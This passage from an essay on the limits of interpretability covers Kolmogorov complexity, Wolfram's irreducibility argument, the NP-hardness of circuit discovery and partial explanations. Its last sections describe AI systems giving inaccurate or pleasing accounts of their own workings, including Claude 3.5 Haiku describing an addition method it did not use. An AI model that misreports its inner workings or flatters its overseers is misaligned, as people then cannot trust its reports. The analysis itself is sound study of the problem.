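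They attribute the difficulty partly to the number of possible games. They suggest that plausible games alone involve 800 moves with 100 options each, which gives 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, games. But a game with a vast number of possibilities can have a simple strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy, even with a thousand heaps, is to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. For example, with heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the right move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

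Perfect play in Go also has a short description in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program could search every possible continuation and choose the best move. But that program would take far longer than the age of the universe to run. People need a short description that is also quick to use, and the contrast with tic-tac-toe shows only that they have not found one for good play in Go.

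Lillicrap and Kording have a better argument that no short description of a network that deals with the everyday world could do what the network does. The description would have to leave out most of the facts the network stores. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. Nobody could work these facts out from general principles, so a network that uses them has to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know a good deal about each.

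They use the same reasoning to reject the comparison with a gas, which a few numbers can summarise. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the effects of events as far back as birth. Averaging over the cells could therefore remove the information that matters, and the same might be true of averaging over the weights in a network.

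This is a strong argument against a short description that works as well as the network, but understanding may not require one. A dictionary contains a huge number of facts that nobody could derive from a rule, yet a person who understands alphabetical order can find any word and say what would happen if two entries swapped places. In the attribution graph for the capital of Texas, the model found the state that contains Dallas and then found that state's capital. It has to store the facts about each city and state, but it may use the same two steps for many other cities. If a network applies a limited number of methods to a vast store of facts, people could learn the methods and look up the facts when they need them.

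The reply fails if the methods are as numerous and irregular as the facts, and researchers do not know whether this is true of large networks. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand, but Chaitin's theorem limits what such a proof could show about any particular network. Their argument relies on the quantity limit, since each fact about balloons is easy to understand and believe.

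### Stones in a wall

Stephen Wolfram thinks that training rarely produces methods that anyone could explain. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that training finds whatever irreducible computation happens to give the right results. He compares this to building a wall from stones that are lying around instead of from bricks made to fit. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available.

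Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than ordinary networks. One is a grid in which every cell follows one of two rules similar to rule 30. He wanted a pattern that starts from a single black cell and lasts exactly 50 steps. His program repeatedly switched the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Each run reached 50 steps with a different arrangement of rules, and most of these arrangements seemed to have no identifiable mechanism. A person can solve the problem much more neatly by using the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but the random search usually didn't find this solution.

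Wolfram concludes that there is a trade-off between power and understandability. If developers limited a network to computations that people could follow, it could not use the irreducible ones, and he doubts that machine learning would then work nearly as well.

However, Wolfram's task did little to favor a general method, because the program had to produce only one pattern. The clock network had to get new sums right, and it found a general method. Wolfram also trained similar grids to calculate a simple function and again saw no mechanism, so a more general task does not guarantee an orderly solution. His examples show that training can produce disorderly solutions, but they don't show that large networks are mostly disorderly.

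OpenAI's more readable networks offer some support for the trade-off, since they need far more computing than ordinary networks to do the same tasks. But they can still do them, so readability is possible. Wolfram expects networks to contain pockets of reducibility, although he is unsure whether they would help us understand anything we want to know. If he is right that the rest is irreducible, the obstacle is the quantity limit, because every step of the calculation is easy to follow but no account of it is much shorter than the steps themselves.

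In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball applies Wolfram's argument to regulation. A group of US senators had suggested that some opaque AI systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Ball replies that networks, like markets, are emergent orders, which develop without a designer and rarely have a neat rational explanation. He thinks rules requiring perfect explanations will age badly. He also quotes Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, who suggested that most of a network's features might be so rare that researchers cannot detect them.

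Ball is probably right that nobody will explain everything a large network does. But an emergent order can still be partly understandable. Economists, for example, can explain why a cap on rents may cause a housing shortage without predicting who will rent which flat. Ball also writes that intelligent machines may never be perfectly predictable, but that does not make them inexplicable. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed a program that people had written by hand. They understood how it worked, although they could not have predicted all its moves without repeating its calculations.

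### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network has a short explanation, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how much computation this search would need. One problem they study is finding a small circuit in a network that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for a single input.

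A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one can be much harder. A network with 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten units, and a computer that checked a billion sets a second would need over eight million years to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. It remains hard if the network has only a few layers, and even if one accepts a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest.

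The problem appears to be harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit may then be impractical, because a network with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass researchers' tests often fail on other inputs.

Similar results apply to explanations that leave out a network's inner workings. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that working out which parts of an input largely determine a network's decision is very hard in general. *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that ignoring unrealistic inputs generally leaves the problem in the same class of difficulty.

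These worst-case results show that for some networks, probably no fast method would work, but they don't show that networks trained on real data are among them. Computers often solve large examples of NP-hard problems. A program for one such problem produced the 200-terabyte proof about red and blue triples, and Adolfi and colleagues show that the search for a circuit on one input can be translated into the same problem. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think experiments so far suggest otherwise.

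Another way to make the search easier is to ask for less. A computer can quickly find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which does the job and contains at least one part that it needs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show what this leaves out. The network has two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1, and six parts:

| Part | A | B | C | D | E | F |
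|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its value | y | x | x | 1 if x and y differ, otherwise 0 | the same as D | always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts have the value 1. B and C always cancel out, as do D and E, so the output is simply y. Several circuits give the same output:

| Circuit | What happens if one removes parts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | It fails without A, but B and C, or D and E, can go |
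| A, B, C | It fails without any one part, but works without both B and C |
| B, D | It fails if one removes anything, although a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| A | It is the smallest circuit that works |

Someone who found the circuit with B and D might say that the network compares its inputs and then uses x to work out y, while someone who found A would say that the network copies y. Both circuits match the network perfectly, so a perfect match does not guarantee a unique explanation.

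The stronger requirements also take more computation to meet. For a network with a million parts, a computer needs about 20 checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit, but it might need up to about a trillion to find one in which no single part is removable. Hadad and colleagues did find some circuits with strong guarantees in image-processing networks, using software that can prove statements about a whole range of inputs. This let them confirm that a circuit would keep matching the network if the image changed slightly. Circuits that other methods had found by testing sample images stopped matching after tiny changes.

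The hardness results do not depend on either limit of human understanding. The search would be just as hard for a computer, and the result of a successful search might be easy to follow.

### Understanding how a network learned

Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining the process that produced an artificial network's weights instead of the weights themselves. They think neuroscientists should also ask how the brain learns to work. A few pages of code and equations can describe how a network's units connect, what counts as an error, and how training adjusts the weights. People who understand these pages can design new networks and predict some effects of changing the process. Similarly, biologists can explain natural selection in a paragraph, although they could never list every birth and death that produced the giraffe.

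A training process can even provide a short, exact description of the weights. AlphaZero needed no human games, so its training program and the starting point for its random choices would in principle be enough to reproduce every weight, if the computers repeated each step exactly. But this would take an enormous amount of computing and would only produce the weights again. For a large language model, the description would also have to include the training text, which is much too long for one person to read.

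Explaining how a network was trained avoids the problem of too much information, because the training process is simpler than the finished network. Such an explanation can help answer questions such as what would happen if the training data contained no French, but it is much less useful for explaining why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers who knew exactly how they had trained their networks to add still had to look inside them to discover that some used the "clock" method and others the "pizza" method.

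### Understanding enough for a purpose

Researchers could also look inside the network but explain only what some purpose requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying they call Dmitry's Koan, according to which one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists likewise may study an animal's organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know.

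This affects how to judge the features that researchers find in language models. The same method may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on the researchers' choices. Some researchers consider this a problem because they assume there is one true list of features. Williams and colleagues think different lists could be useful for different purposes, such as controlling what a model writes or detecting deception.

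A partial explanation is much safer to use if people know where it stops working. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the gears that let a car's wheels turn at different speeds. An explanation based on the gears won't predict what happens when their teeth wear down, but a mechanic can easily see that worn teeth are outside its scope. OpenAI's explanation of how a small network closes brackets was similarly useful because it predicted that the network would fail on long lists. For most features in large language models, nobody knows where the explanations stop working.

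Explaining only what a purpose requires gets around the quantity limit when the purpose is modest, but helps much less when the purpose is demanding. A person who wants to know why a model got one date wrong may need only a small circuit that explains that answer. A person who wants a guarantee that the model will never help with a certain crime needs an explanation that covers every possible request, and Adolfi and colleagues found this kind the hardest to obtain.

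### Letting AI systems explain

Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that a future AI might understand a network that humans never could, and might then explain it to us. An AI system could read every weight, test millions of possible circuits and report only what someone asked about. This would help with the problem of too much information, as long as the answer was short enough for a person to follow.

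People might prefer a pleasing explanation to a true one. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), the philosopher Claus Beisbart says that to understand why something is so, a person needs an explanation that is correct in its main points. She must also accept it, have a good reason for accepting it, and be able to draw conclusions from it. She could accept a fluent but false explanation and feel that she understands, even though the explanation fails the first requirement.

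If developers trained an AI system to give explanations that people rated highly, the training might favour familiar explanations over accurate ones. Ordinary training can already have a similar effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers described the method taught in schools, which it had not used. The school method gives the right answer, so checking the answer would not have exposed the mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to match the steps inside the network as well as its result.

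People could test an AI's explanation of a network by using it to predict what will happen when they change something inside the network. Such tests will catch frequent errors much more easily than rare ones. If an explanation is wrong in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that 100 random tests will all miss the problem (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but only a 5% chance that 300 will. If it is wrong in one case in a million, reducing the chance to 5% takes about three million tests. Someone worried about rare but dangerous behaviour would need a proof, or a way to search for cases where the explanation is likely to fail.

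If an AI finds a circuit that explains one output, people may not need to trust the AI, because they can run the circuit and see whether the output matches. They would still have to check that the circuit reflects how the network works, since several circuits can give the same output. If the circuit is supposed to work on every input, checking it may be too hard. A proof could replace the check, just as Lean can confirm a mathematical result that nobody understands. But a proof that the circuit always matches the network would not explain what the circuit's parts mean.

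Letting AI systems explain networks also doesn't solve the problem of unintuitive explanations. Suppose an AI gives a correct explanation that conflicts with what people expect, as AlphaZero's moves conflicted with what the grandmasters expected. People might reject it and ask for another. An AI trained to satisfy them could then offer a more familiar one, and they might never learn that the first explanation was right.
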